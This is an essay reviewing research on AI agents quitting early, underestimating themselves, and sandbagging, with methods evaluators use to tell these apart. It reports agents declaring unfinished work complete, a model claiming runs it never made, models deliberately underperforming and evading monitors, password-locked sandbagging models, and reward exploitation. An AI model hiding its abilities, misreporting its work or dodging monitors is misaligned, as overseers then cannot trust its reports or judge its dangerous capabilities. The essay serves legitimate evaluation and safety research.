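*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) examined agents on two collections of long tasks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE. In AutoLab, the agent ended 66% of runs itself, at a median of 32% of the available budget. In FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit, at a median of 53% of it. The agents tended to stop soon after submitting work. Once the researchers accounted for this, a recent lack of improvement did not help predict when an agent would stop. The last submission was a new best only 26 to 30% of the time, compared with 44 to 47% for earlier submissions in the same runs. The agents seem to stop more out of habit after submitting something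 than because they have judged further progress impossible.

Agents sometimes stop before finishing the required work. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks done on behalf of patients, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended when the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Many of the agents reported that the case was complete when it wasn't. If they believed those reports, they stopped because they overestimated what they had done, not because they expected to fail.

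Training that rewards short answers, which cost less to generate, could produce this behavior by teaching a model to stop early regardless of its chances of success. Sutherland's description of OpenAI's prompt as mostly "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort" fits this explanation. But neither benchmark varied the reward for length, so although they show that early stopping is common, they don't show that this kind of training causes it. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped at a median of 21% of the budget, while some other models typically used all of it. Companies' training data probably contains broadly similar text about AI, so differences this large may come more from post-training.

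Small models show the same tendency on simpler tasks. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) tested two of them on searching images and found that giving up or answering too soon accounted for 75% of one model's failures and 85% of the other's. People's doubts about AI are unlikely to explain why a model stops looking at a picture, although general claims that AI has poor vision could contribute.

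Models can also keep going after judging that it is pointless to continue. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave small agents a source of information that kept failing. The agents rarely used their own judgments of the evidence to decide when to stop. When they knew how many actions they had, they answered at the deadline. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 actions roughly doubled their use of the failing source but did not make them more successful. Changing such a model's expectations might therefore affect how long it works much less than changing its stated budget would.

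For an evaluator who sees only the unfinished work, any of these habits could resemble sandbagging (strategic underperformance).

### Are models imitating reluctant people?

Pretraining data contains many examples of people declining tedious or hopeless work, and models may have learned to do the same. Goedecke gives two examples from older models. When asked to count from zero to 100, they counted to ten and then skipped to "99, 100", as a bored person might. Early coding agents that were asked to review every file in a project would check a few and decide that the request was unreasonable. A model that does this may just be acting like a person for whom the task would take all day, without holding any belief about AI's weaknesses.

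But imitation would not always make a model give up sooner. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested models on a task in which people tend to stick with a goal even when another would bring a greater reward. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar bias, but in other models the bias ranged from one extreme to the other. If imitating people fully explained persistence, models trained on similar human writing should have been more alike.

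The best human researchers are unusually persistent, so a model's persistence depends on whom it imitates. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that the system would abandon an idea after one negative experiment. An experienced scientist would first suspect a mistake in the code, since first experiments rarely work. *Agon* attributes this behavior to a lack of intrinsic drive. Another possible cause, which nobody appears to have tested, is training on published papers. Papers seldom describe the failed attempts before a success, so a model that learns about research from them may expect good ideas to work the first time.

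### More attempts or more confidence?

Encouragement in the 2026 cases came with much more computing time, which can turn failure into success by itself. Suppose that each idea has a probability q of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.1%, the chance of a success within 650 ideas is 48%, so 650 failures in a row would be unremarkable. Another 1,350 ideas would then have a 74% chance of including at least one success. A message that said only "continue" could therefore lead to a success without making the model more confident or its ideas better.

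Encouragement may still have caused the extra work. But if so, an automatic instruction to continue might have worked just as well, and the model's beliefs about its abilities would matter only because nobody had set a minimum amount of effort.

Anthropic's other main cryptography result offers a rough comparison. Claude Mythos Preview also found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, at a similar cost of about $100,000. The project's supervisor mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas, and Anthropic doesn't describe any trouble getting Claude to work on the problem. HAWK is much newer and less studied than AES, which fits the explanation based on reputation.

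In the HAWK project, one Claude agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another agent working on the same idea found a way to use it. If both agents ran on the same model, their judgments must have differed because of chance or what each had seen during the work, not because of training data. Running several agents can therefore protect against one of them giving up, even if none becomes more confident.

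Weak evidence also suggests that encouragement does more than keep models working longer. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic process repeatedly selects and modifies the better ones. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that phrases such as "You can do this" seemed to help, but added, "We don't know why." The program surrounding the model can keep the search going even if the model expects to fail, so if encouragement did help, it may have done so by changing the ideas the model proposed. However, the article describes no controlled test, and Joshi and colleagues found that praise had no advantage over threats on ordinary reasoning questions.

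More effort in the same direction can also be wasted. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes using AI agents to attempt a set of research-level problems. On one problem, the agents spent eight hours in a loop called TryHarder without success. A person then asked, "what kind of problem is this?", which made them list different ways of approaching it. They found an elementary proof within fifteen minutes. The earlier work may have helped, but the question was useful because it redirected the agents, not because it reassured them.

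### What would an equal-compute test look like?

No published study appears to have compared encouraging and neutral prompts on open problems while giving both the same amount of computing time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) used a fixed budget but didn't vary how encouraging the prompt was. It gave five models a budget of $300 per problem on 68 open problems posed by or associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none, which shows that the choice of model matters when budgets are equal.

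The same setup could test encouragement. Whenever the model stopped before using its budget, a program would automatically send one of these messages:

- Continue working on the problem.
- You are capable of solving this. Continue working on the problem.
- AI systems have recently solved problems as hard as this one. Continue working on the problem.
- Set aside your current approach and try a different one.

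If all four messages worked equally well, the extra effort would be the likely cause of any progress. If the third message worked better than the first, that would suggest that claims about AI's abilities matter, especially if a similar claim about human mathematicians had no effect. The researchers would also need to keep the agents' setup fixed, because Claude rewrote its own setup after the first message in the AES project.

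Such a test would be expensive on problems this hard. Researchers would need about 750 attempts with each message to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 3% to 6%. At $300 per attempt, comparing two messages would cost about $450,000. Using problems that people solved after the model's training data ended would be cheaper if the model could solve a larger share of them.

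### An internal signal of being on the right track

Raising a model's confidence could make it more or less successful, and the internal signal that Jiang and colleagues call the "value axis" shows why.

To find it, they started with 300 artificial conversations in which a model edits paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. After each attempt it receives +1 or −1, and at some point it works out the rule. The researchers had Qwen3-8B process the first paragraph written after this discovery and compared its activity before and after the text that satisfied the rule. The value axis is the average difference,

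v = average over conversations of (mean activity after − mean activity before).

The signal generalized beyond the rules used to find it. On 25 new rules, activity along this axis distinguished text before the rule was satisfied from text after it, with an AUROC above 0.95 (chance is 0.5).

The signal also appeared in competition mathematics, where no one gave the model feedback. It was lower on average in attempts where the model changed course with words like "Wait", and it fell sharply just before the change. Raising the signal artificially made the model less likely to correct itself and more likely to predict that its unfinished attempt would succeed. Lowering it had the opposite effects.

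In these experiments, low confidence in an approach made the model explore alternatives, which hard problems often require. Low confidence in ever solving the problem instead gives the model a reason to quit. The messages in the AES project addressed both by telling Claude that the problem was worth pursuing and that its search for simple attacks was not good enough. A general boost in confidence might have prolonged that search, like the eight hours spent in TryHarder.

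Training can shift the signal. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model on school mathematics problems, the signal rose for correct answers to new problems from the same benchmark, but not for a harder mathematics benchmark. The signal could also rise for reasons unrelated to skill. Models trained to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "accordion", wrote code with fewer explanatory comments when they had to use that word in variable names. They behaved as if they were more confident in the code, although the word did not affect whether the code was correct.

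These results make it plausible that training text could change a model's internal signal of whether it is on the right track. But the researchers worked mainly with one small model and did not study whether the signal arises in pretraining or post-training. They also measured changes of approach, not decisions to give up. The missing experiment on training text could also check whether the signal starts lower on tasks that require the criticized skill.

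## How can evaluators tell a model that underrates itself from one that hides its ability?

Claude gave up early on the cryptography problem in July 2026, apparently because it believed the problem was hopeless. Its behavior looked something like sandbagging (strategic underperformance). An evaluator who saw only that Claude had found nothing could not have told whether it was sandbagging, saw no hope of success, or lacked the skill.

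*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from safety refusals, because a sandbagging model deliberately holds back an ability in some contexts that it shows in others. A low score can also have three other causes:

- The model sincerely underestimates itself, so it declines the task, gives up early or makes little effort.
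- The evaluator elicits the ability poorly, for example with a confusing prompt, too little time or a missing tool.
- The model can't do the task, even with the best help.

If L is a model's latent capability, its score is roughly

S = L − h − u − e,

where h is the loss from hiding, u the loss from underestimation and e the loss from poor elicitation. A score of 40% could come from a model that can solve only 40% of the problems. It could also come from a model that can solve 70% and loses 30 points to any one of the other causes. The evaluator sees only S, so a single test can't reveal which it was.

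Models also sometimes say they can't do something when they can but won't, as Claude 3 Sonnet did about drawing a bomb. Anthropic calls this "sandbagging-like" and compares it to a parent telling a toddler there are no raisins left.

### Why the cause of a low score matters

A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a model can also have the ability and score low. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, because a developer may release a model with weaker safeguards if the tests suggest that it couldn't do much harm.

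In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whether the model outperformed experts on one test depends on how unanswered questions are scored. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure presumably lies in between, unless the model also got questions wrong that it could have answered. This adjustment accounts for open refusals, but not for low effort or deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI describes its capability results in general as a lower bound, since better prompts, longer runs or further training could reveal more ability.

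Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by running some of these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't had the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Even that version of Claude Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed.

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The model's *System Card* (2026) attributes this to weaknesses such as "weak novel ideation" and poor strategic judgment. A lack of new ideas could come from low expectations as well as from low ability. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, had its key idea in the cryptography project only after a person told it to stop looking for easy results. But testers found Mythos 5.1's first plans too optimistic, which doesn't suggest modesty, and the model kept returning to the same designs however they prompted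 it. Anthropic also restricted access to some of the model's biology skills, so its safety case did not depend entirely on the model lacking the ability.

### What each cause predicts

The table shows how a model's score should respond to five checks, and how the model's predicted score should compare with its actual score. A tick means researchers have tested something close to the expected result, often on models they had trained or told to behave in the relevant way. Not every test came out as expected.

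| Check | Hides its ability | Underrates itself | Poorly elicited | Lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require an answer | Stays low or falls below chance ✓ | Rises ✓ | Rises if the test invited the model to decline ✓ | Stays near chance |
| Encourage the model | Little change ✓ | Rises | May rise with any new wording ✓ | Little change |
| Allow more attempts | Little change, apart from slips | Rises if the model uses them | Rises if time was short | Little change |
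| Train on a few correct examples | Rises sharply ✓ | Probably rises | Rises ✓ | Rises slightly ✓ |
| Warn that a high score has bad consequences | Falls ✓ | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Compare predicted and actual scores | Both low | Prediction too low ✓ | Prediction too high | Prediction accurate or too high ✓ |

Requiring an answer helps a model that underrates itself because it can no longer decline. The models that Wu and colleagues trained to believe they were incapable were about as accurate as the others when they had to answer. Requiring an answer also helps when the test had offered a tempting way out, such as an "Unknown" option. A model without the ability has to guess, which gives a score of about 10% on questions with ten options. But this check works only for short questions, since nobody can force a model to come up with a good idea about an open problem.

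A model that hides its ability might score below chance. Psychologists use below-chance scores to detect people who fake cognitive problems, because someone who consistently avoids the right answers must know them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on 2,000 ten-option questions from four subjects. None of them scored significantly below chance, or 10%, in any subject. Two mostly ignored the instruction, and the third, Llama 3 8B, picked option E or F for 58% of its answers, regardless of which option was correct.

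When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the least likely answer, Qwen 2.5 7B got only 2.4% of economics questions right. So it could avoid correct answers, but it didn't when told to underperform. A score well below chance is therefore good evidence that a model can recognize the right answers, while a score at or above chance doesn't rule out sandbagging. Llama's repeated letters are ambiguous too, because a model that expected to fail might also guess without reading the options.

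Encouragement should help a model that underrates itself, if the model believes it. It doesn't remove a model's reason for hiding its ability or supply a missing skill. However, a model might also improve after encouragement because the new wording happened to fix a poor prompt. The 2026 research cases didn't compare encouragement with a neutral message, so the cell for models that underrate themselves has no tick.

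More attempts help if the model ran out of time or stopped too soon, but a model that gives up after a minute may do so every time. Requiring a minimum amount of work per attempt could therefore matter more than the number of attempts. A model that lacks the ability will keep failing, and one that hides it should also fail, except when it slips and solves the problem. If it slips in 1% of attempts, there is a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. One success on a problem too hard to solve by luck would show that the ability exists. No published study appears to have used repeated attempts to distinguish these causes of failure.

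A few correct examples should help a model use an ability it already has, whatever kept it from doing so before. They can't teach a broad new skill, though they can teach the expected format or a useful trick. A sharp rise in the model's score therefore suggests that the original score understated its ability, but doesn't show why. Researchers have tried this method on models that hide their ability and on ordinary models, but apparently not on models that underrate themselves.

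Only a model that hides its ability for a reason should perform differently depending on the consequences of a high score. According to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models could underperform when a prompt led them to expect bad consequences from high ability, such as shutdown or the removal of knowledge. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes that the models could do this selectively, scoring lower on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance.

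*Propensities Please* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a model answers data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that it has answered ten correctly and will lose some of its abilities if it answers more. The drop in score with the note estimates sandbagging without requiring evaluators to know the model's full ability. This estimate would be too low if the model also held back without the note. The model's instructions told it to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, so the evaluation can't show whether a model would do so unprompted.

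Evaluators can detect underestimation when a model has to try and scores higher than it predicted, as Wu's incapable models did. A model that lacks the ability may predict its low score accurately, but small models often predict much higher scores than they get. Poor elicitation should also make predictions too high, because the model doesn't expect the test to lower its score. A careful sandbagger, however, could predict a low score and then deliberately produce one. It would look perfectly calibrated, so good calibration isn't evidence of honesty unless the evaluator has another measure of what the model can do.

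### An auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a blind test of many of these methods with outside partners. In the test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models and another tried to work out which ones were hiding an ability. Two were, because the builders had "password-locked" them, meaning they had trained them to do badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a particular signal. The builders could use the signal to prove that the ability was still there. Greenblatt and colleagues had used such models in 2024 and found that training on a few examples could recover the locked ability.

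The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table gives their confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it did | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
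| Oak | Hid its ability on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Hid nothing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Hid nothing | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Hid nothing | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly at first and two by the end. Their errors with Yew are the most relevant to underestimation. Yew was a copy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, padded to seem larger. They expected it to be more capable than it was, so they found ordinary mistakes suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. Evaluators could just as easily misread a capable model that gives up early, because its behavior also falls short of what they expect.

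Automated analysis had the same weakness. Baobab was performing normally, but an AI agent that read its transcripts took its 49.9% score on difficult science questions as a possible sign that the model was aiming for a score that wouldn't attract attention.

Changing the prompt did not separate the two groups either. Some prompts that seemed unrelated to the task raised honest models' scores at least as much as those of models hiding their ability. Cedar improved less than some honest models. An evaluator who relied on encouragement would therefore have been more suspicious of the wrong models.

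Training on a single correct solution worked much better. It restored all of the hidden ability in Cedar and, in an analysis after the game, in Oak. But it also raised scores by 10 points for Baobab on the science questions and for the original Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reasoning tasks. The size of the gain could also be misleading. Oak improved by about 35 points on the task where it was sandbagging, although the password raised its score by only 13, so training had apparently done more than undo the hiding.

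Taylor and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the models' internal numbers, which might disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. They divided the best accuracy with noise by the accuracy without it. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify sandbagging reliably.

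The researchers recommend that, for now, developers train models on correct examples to remove any sandbagging, without waiting to detect it. This should also work for models that underrate themselves, since an evaluator can recover the ability without knowing why the model wasn't using it. But the method needs correct solutions to similar tasks. Oak did not improve on its hidden skill after training on other kinds of tasks. Open research problems, where models have most clearly given up too soon, have no known solutions to train on.

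Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that hides its ability in pursuit of a goal. The main game included only two password-locked models, both made from the same Llama model, so the results can't show how often the method would fail.

### Can evaluators read the answer in a model's reasoning?

OpenAI says that an evaluator who sees only what a model does would struggle to tell intentional failure from inability. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can give more evidence. A model that writes "this is impossible" and stops probably has a different problem from one that writes "I should get this wrong".

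But a model's stated intentions don't always match its behavior. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* reports that models doing coding tasks wrote that they intended to underperform and then produced correct code. A model can also act on an intention that its reasoning omits. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, monitors usually missed the deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

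Those experiments measured what Astra could do when instructed, not what it does by choice. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that Astra is holding back on safety tasks it doesn't like. This is one researcher's suspicion, and a model that expected to fail at such tasks might behave similarly.

Anthropic looked for signs of sandbagging in 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 taking tests of dangerous abilities. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the transcripts were a random sample and the grader would have detected every visible sign, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% (3/800) of such transcripts contain one. Cedar, however, left no visible signs for the auditors to find. Because the search was for sandbagging, the grader could also have treated a transcript in which the model sincerely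 gave up too soon as an honest failure.

Evaluators could use the same audit to look for underestimation by checking whether the model dismissed an approach without trying it, stopped with most of its budget left, or called a solvable problem impossible. They could then restart those attempts with an instruction to continue. Outside evaluators often lack the time for this. Apollo Research, for example, had three days to test Astra for deception.

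### Would a deception detector notice an honest mistake?

Some researchers are building detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Even a perfect detector should find no deception in a model that sincerely believes it can't do a task. The evaluator might then conclude that the model's low score reflects a lack of ability, even though the detector has ruled out only deception.

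To test these detectors, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive or honest, which requires knowing what a model believes and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three Google DeepMind researchers, illustrates the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether the dog behaves differently when its owner is clearly sceptical.

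When a model says "I can't do this", it could be lying, stating a sincere belief or repeating a phrase learned from example conversations. To tell these apart, evaluators could offer the model a bet on its own success and assure it that a high score will have no bad consequences. A model that sincerely doubts itself should still decline the bet. A model that lied to avoid those consequences might accept if it believes the assurance. A model repeating a learned phrase might say that it can't do the task but take the bet anyway. Nobody appears to have run this comparison.

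Prompts can make beliefs even harder to establish. The DeepMind researchers argue that some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be honest both times. For example, telling a model in the prompt that it is weak at chemistry might make it doubt an ability it correctly described elsewhere. The researchers also argue that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is trying to deceive. The same uncertainty applies to most sandbagging experiments, which instruct the model to underperform, and to a model that merely acts out the sandbagging AIs in its training text.

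Password-locked models don't need instructions to underperform, but they may not have the relevant beliefs either. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these models might not represent themselves as underperforming, which would place them between a poorly elicited model and a scheming one. In the auditing game, a detector trained on honest and dishonest statements gave Cedar high deception scores across many tasks. But on tic-tac-toe, the scores tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

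Methods that describe a model's internal activity in more detail might help. Anthropic uses a tool that translates this activity into words, so investigators can compare it with what the model writes. In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 claimed that a new game-playing program had won "in my runs". The tool's description of its internal activity at that point included a statement that the model had never run the program. The same comparison could show whether a model that claims to have no solution represents one internally.

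*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* found consistent differences between honest and sandbagging conditions in how attention heads, the model components that move information between parts of a text, work together. But a model that sincerely underrates itself could resemble either condition, so researchers would need to include such models in the comparison before using these differences to identify deceit.

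### Calling doubt deceit, or deceit doubt

Suppose 100 models score lower than expected. Two are hiding their ability, 28 either underrate themselves or were poorly tested, and 70 lack the ability. Evaluators train each model on one correct example. Scores rise sharply for all 30 models that had unused ability, and for 7 of the other 70 because the example taught them something. Of the 37 models that improved, 2, or about 5%, were hiding their ability. Treating every such gain as proof of deceit would wrongly accuse 35 models, while always assuming that a model underrated itself or was poorly tested would mean trusting the 2 deceptive ones.

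The evaluator can use the higher score for all 37 to choose safeguards without settling the cause. The cause matters more when deciding what to do next. If a model deliberately hid one ability, its results on other safety tests may be unreliable too. If it sincerely underrated itself, the evaluator should instead recheck tasks where giving up is easy, such as long projects and open problems.

Mistaking doubt for deceit could also teach a model to hide its underperformance. If a developer penalizes the model for saying "I can't", it might stop saying so but still make little effort. Taylor and colleagues mention a similar risk, that training against explicit refusals could accidentally produce hidden underperformance. The opposite mistake is more dangerous when the hidden ability is itself dangerous. Evaluators who took a sandbagging model for a modest one would encourage it, see no improvement,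 and conclude that it couldn't do the task.

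## Can training or prompting give a model an accurate view of its abilities?

Training can teach a small model to decline most of the mathematics problems it would get wrong while still solving most of the ones it can. It is less clear that training can give a model a more accurate general view of its abilities. In an August 2026 study, three models got better at predicting their own behavior overall, but not reliably better at predicting whether they would answer correctly.

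### Why aim for calibration instead of confidence?

A developer whose model gives up too soon might try to make it more confident. This would help where the model underrates its abilities but do harm where it overrates them, and most measurements suggest that overrating is more common. An overconfident model may claim to have finished work it hasn't, answer questions it should decline, or waste computing time on problems it can't solve.

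The waste can be expensive. Using the full budget on all 68 problems in the FrontierMath Erdős test would cost $20,400 per model, or about $10,200 for each of the two problems GPT-6 Astra solved. The other four models could have spent as much without solving any.

Developers can instead reward accurate confidence. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, describe a method called RLCR, in which a model gives an answer along with its confidence q that the answer is right. Its reward is

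r = y − (y − q)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is

p² − (p − q)².

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if its stated confidence is 70%, and about 0.43 if it is 95% or 45%. Overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size therefore lower the average score equally.

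The reward for correct answers is also necessary. If the reward were only −(y − q)², a model could get a perfect score by failing every question on purpose and predicting that it would fail. Training for calibration alone could therefore encourage sandbagging.

Tice and colleagues used training documents about well-behaved AI. Adding more praise of AI to the training data would be a similar approach, but it would be less precise because it could raise a model's estimates of its ability as much on tasks it can't do as on tasks it can.

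### What do developers tell models about themselves?

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution*, a document that describes its models, at various stages of training them, according to the company's *Claude's new constitution*. In the document, Askell and Carlsmith call Claude "highly capable" and ask it to try "to accurately predict your own behaviors when asked to do so". They also list models' "limited knowledge of themselves" among the main reasons that AI systems can be unsafe or less useful than they should be.

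Telling a model that it is "highly capable" doesn't help it judge whether it can count a row of 300 letters. Asking it for accurate predictions is more useful in principle, but it can only give them if it has some way to tell what it will do.

The constitution also warns that training Claude on even a narrow behavior can change its broader sense of who it is. In its example, Claude is trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, and might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. A model trained to decline long calculations might similarly conclude that it is bad at mathematics. Askell and Carlsmith try to prevent one such misunderstanding by explaining that limits on Claude's independence reflect present circumstances, not a fixed judgment of its abilities.

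OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way a model can reduce the impact of its errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target for future behavior. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. Those scores cover the Spec as a whole, so a model could score well and still be poorly calibrated.

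### Facts, examples and past results

A developer could also give a model specific facts, such as "You solve about 90% of problems like this one when you can run code." However, developers can measure a model's final abilities only after training it. They can then put the results in the prompt, but the model may not believe them. Qwen3-8B, for example, rarely believed surprising facts in its prompt.

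Examples of long, difficult tasks that the model has completed would at least show that such tasks are possible. But if a developer includes only successes, the model can't learn how often it fails. In the study by Jhaveri and colleagues, training Gemma on its own correct solutions didn't make it more accurate either.

A record of successes and failures is more informative. Suppose that text about older systems leads a model to expect a 20% success rate, and that it gives this expectation as much weight as the results of 10 attempts. If its record then shows k successes in n attempts, its new estimate should be

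(10 × 0.20 + k) / (10 + n).

The estimate is 67% after 18 successes in 20 attempts and 84% after 90 in 100, which is close to the observed success rate of 90%. The old text matters less as the record grows, as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones.

Real models use such records less well than this. Models in Blandfort and Pawar's study still predicted their own behavior poorly after seeing part of their record. Some models in the contract experiment became more cautious after failing, but they did not get better at choosing tasks.

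### Training models to predict themselves

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning can make models' predictions about themselves more accurate. Its benchmark has nine kinds of question, including whether a change to a prompt would change the model's answer, how often a feature would appear in its output, and how likely it is to answer correctly. The researchers run the model and compare what it does with what it predicted.

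Even leading models make simple mistakes when predicting their own behavior. In one example, a word problem implied that a man weighed 498 pounds, and researchers added a note giving his recorded weight as 497. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that they would ignore the note, but GPT-5.5 used the note's incorrect weight in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini used it in all 10.

Zeng and colleagues measure skill by how much a model's predictions improve on a simple guess. For the question about answering correctly,

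skill = average of [1 − (r − g)²] − average of [1 − (ḡ − g)²],

where r is the predicted chance of success on a problem, g is the measured success rate on that problem, and ḡ is the model's average success rate. A score of zero is no better than always predicting the average. Perfect predictions would score at most 0.25 on this question, and they would reach that only if the model always solved half the problems and never solved the rest. Across all nine kinds of question, the best of 18 models scored 0.147.

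For training, the researchers used about 100 public datasets that were not in the benchmark. A second language model proposed changes to the prompts, and the researchers recorded how the model being trained responded to the original and changed versions. They took the correct answers to questions about the model's behavior from these records. The model then answered each question many times, earning up to 1 point for accuracy and 0.5 for using the requested format. Training made the answers that scored above average more likely.

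The table shows skill before and after training on all the kinds of question together.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | "Will I answer correctly?", before | "Will I answer correctly?", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.048 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.028 | −0.003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 0.012 | −0.044 |

All three models improved overall, but part of the improvement came from giving answers in a format the scoring program could read. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions accounted for 88% of Qwen's gain in raw score, 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's.

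The results for predicting success were less encouraging. After training, Llama was slightly better than the simple guess, Qwen was about equal to it, and GPT-OSS had become worse. Training on this question alone left all three with scores slightly below zero. For mathematics problems, the question was unusual because it showed the model the correct answer and asked whether its own would match. A model that can see the answer may misjudge how hard the problem is without it.

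Zeng and colleagues don't interpret the overall gains as evidence that models developed special access to their own internal processes. If they had, each model should predict itself better than another model can. But a trained Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than a trained Llama could. The evidence is mixed, because Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted itself better than the other did. The researchers conclude that success depends at least as much on a model's general ability as on whether it is predicting itself.

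A model's predictions can be useful whatever their source. But if they come from general knowledge of how language models behave, outdated text about AI could still mislead the model after this kind of training.

### Does agreeing with itself make a model right?

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried a cheaper method that doesn't check whether the model can do a task. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each task eight times. Its reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority:

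r = (judgments in the majority) / 8.

If it calls a task feasible six times and infeasible twice, it earns 0.75.

Kale and Dhami trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for 30 rounds, starting with 100 checked examples. They measured how often a model's later judgment of a task it had invented matched the task's original label. This rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for Llama and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen. The reported gains of up to 28% are relative to the starting score, and the largest gain was about 9.6 percentage points. On SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1% to 63.1% for Llama and from 62.2% to 68.3% for Qwen.

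The SelfAware result suggests that the models learned more than consistency, but recognizing that a question has no known answer is different from knowing whether one can solve a problem that others can solve.

The reward could strengthen a false belief. A model that calls letter counting infeasible eight times out of eight earns the full reward, even if it can count letters perfectly. The reward may also fail to separate ability from permission. One task that Qwen labelled infeasible late in training was finding a way to extract social security numbers from customer emails. That label may reflect what the model should do rather than what it can do.

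Kale and Dhami also found that models exploited the reward by inventing tasks that were too simple or too complex, so the researchers added filters to remove those tasks. They did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters, or compare the models' judgments with how well the models did on the tasks they had labelled.

### Teaching a model when to stop

Reinforcement learning often rewards only success, so a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know." In an example from Arora and colleagues, a model trained this way ran out of ideas on a geometry problem and wrote, "I'll guess 1." An obvious solution is to give a correct answer 1 point, "I don't know" c points, and a wrong answer none. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above c.

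But that reward can teach a model to decline every problem. If the model starts with a 10% chance of solving each problem and c is 0.4, declining gives four times the average reward of trying. The model therefore learns to decline and misses the practice that could have improved it. The researchers saw this happen in a maze where a small neural network could either look for the goal or retreat to an easy safe square. With standard training, the network soon retreated every time for all the values of c they tried from 0.3 up, but it almost never retreated when c was 0.1.

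Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error)).

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero. Raising that chance from 1% to 2% adds as much to the term as raising it from 50% to 100%, so the term strongly favors continued attempts when a model nearly always declines.

The researchers used this method to train Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems at five levels of caution. A sentence in the prompt indicated the level, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, moving from the least to the most cautious level cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

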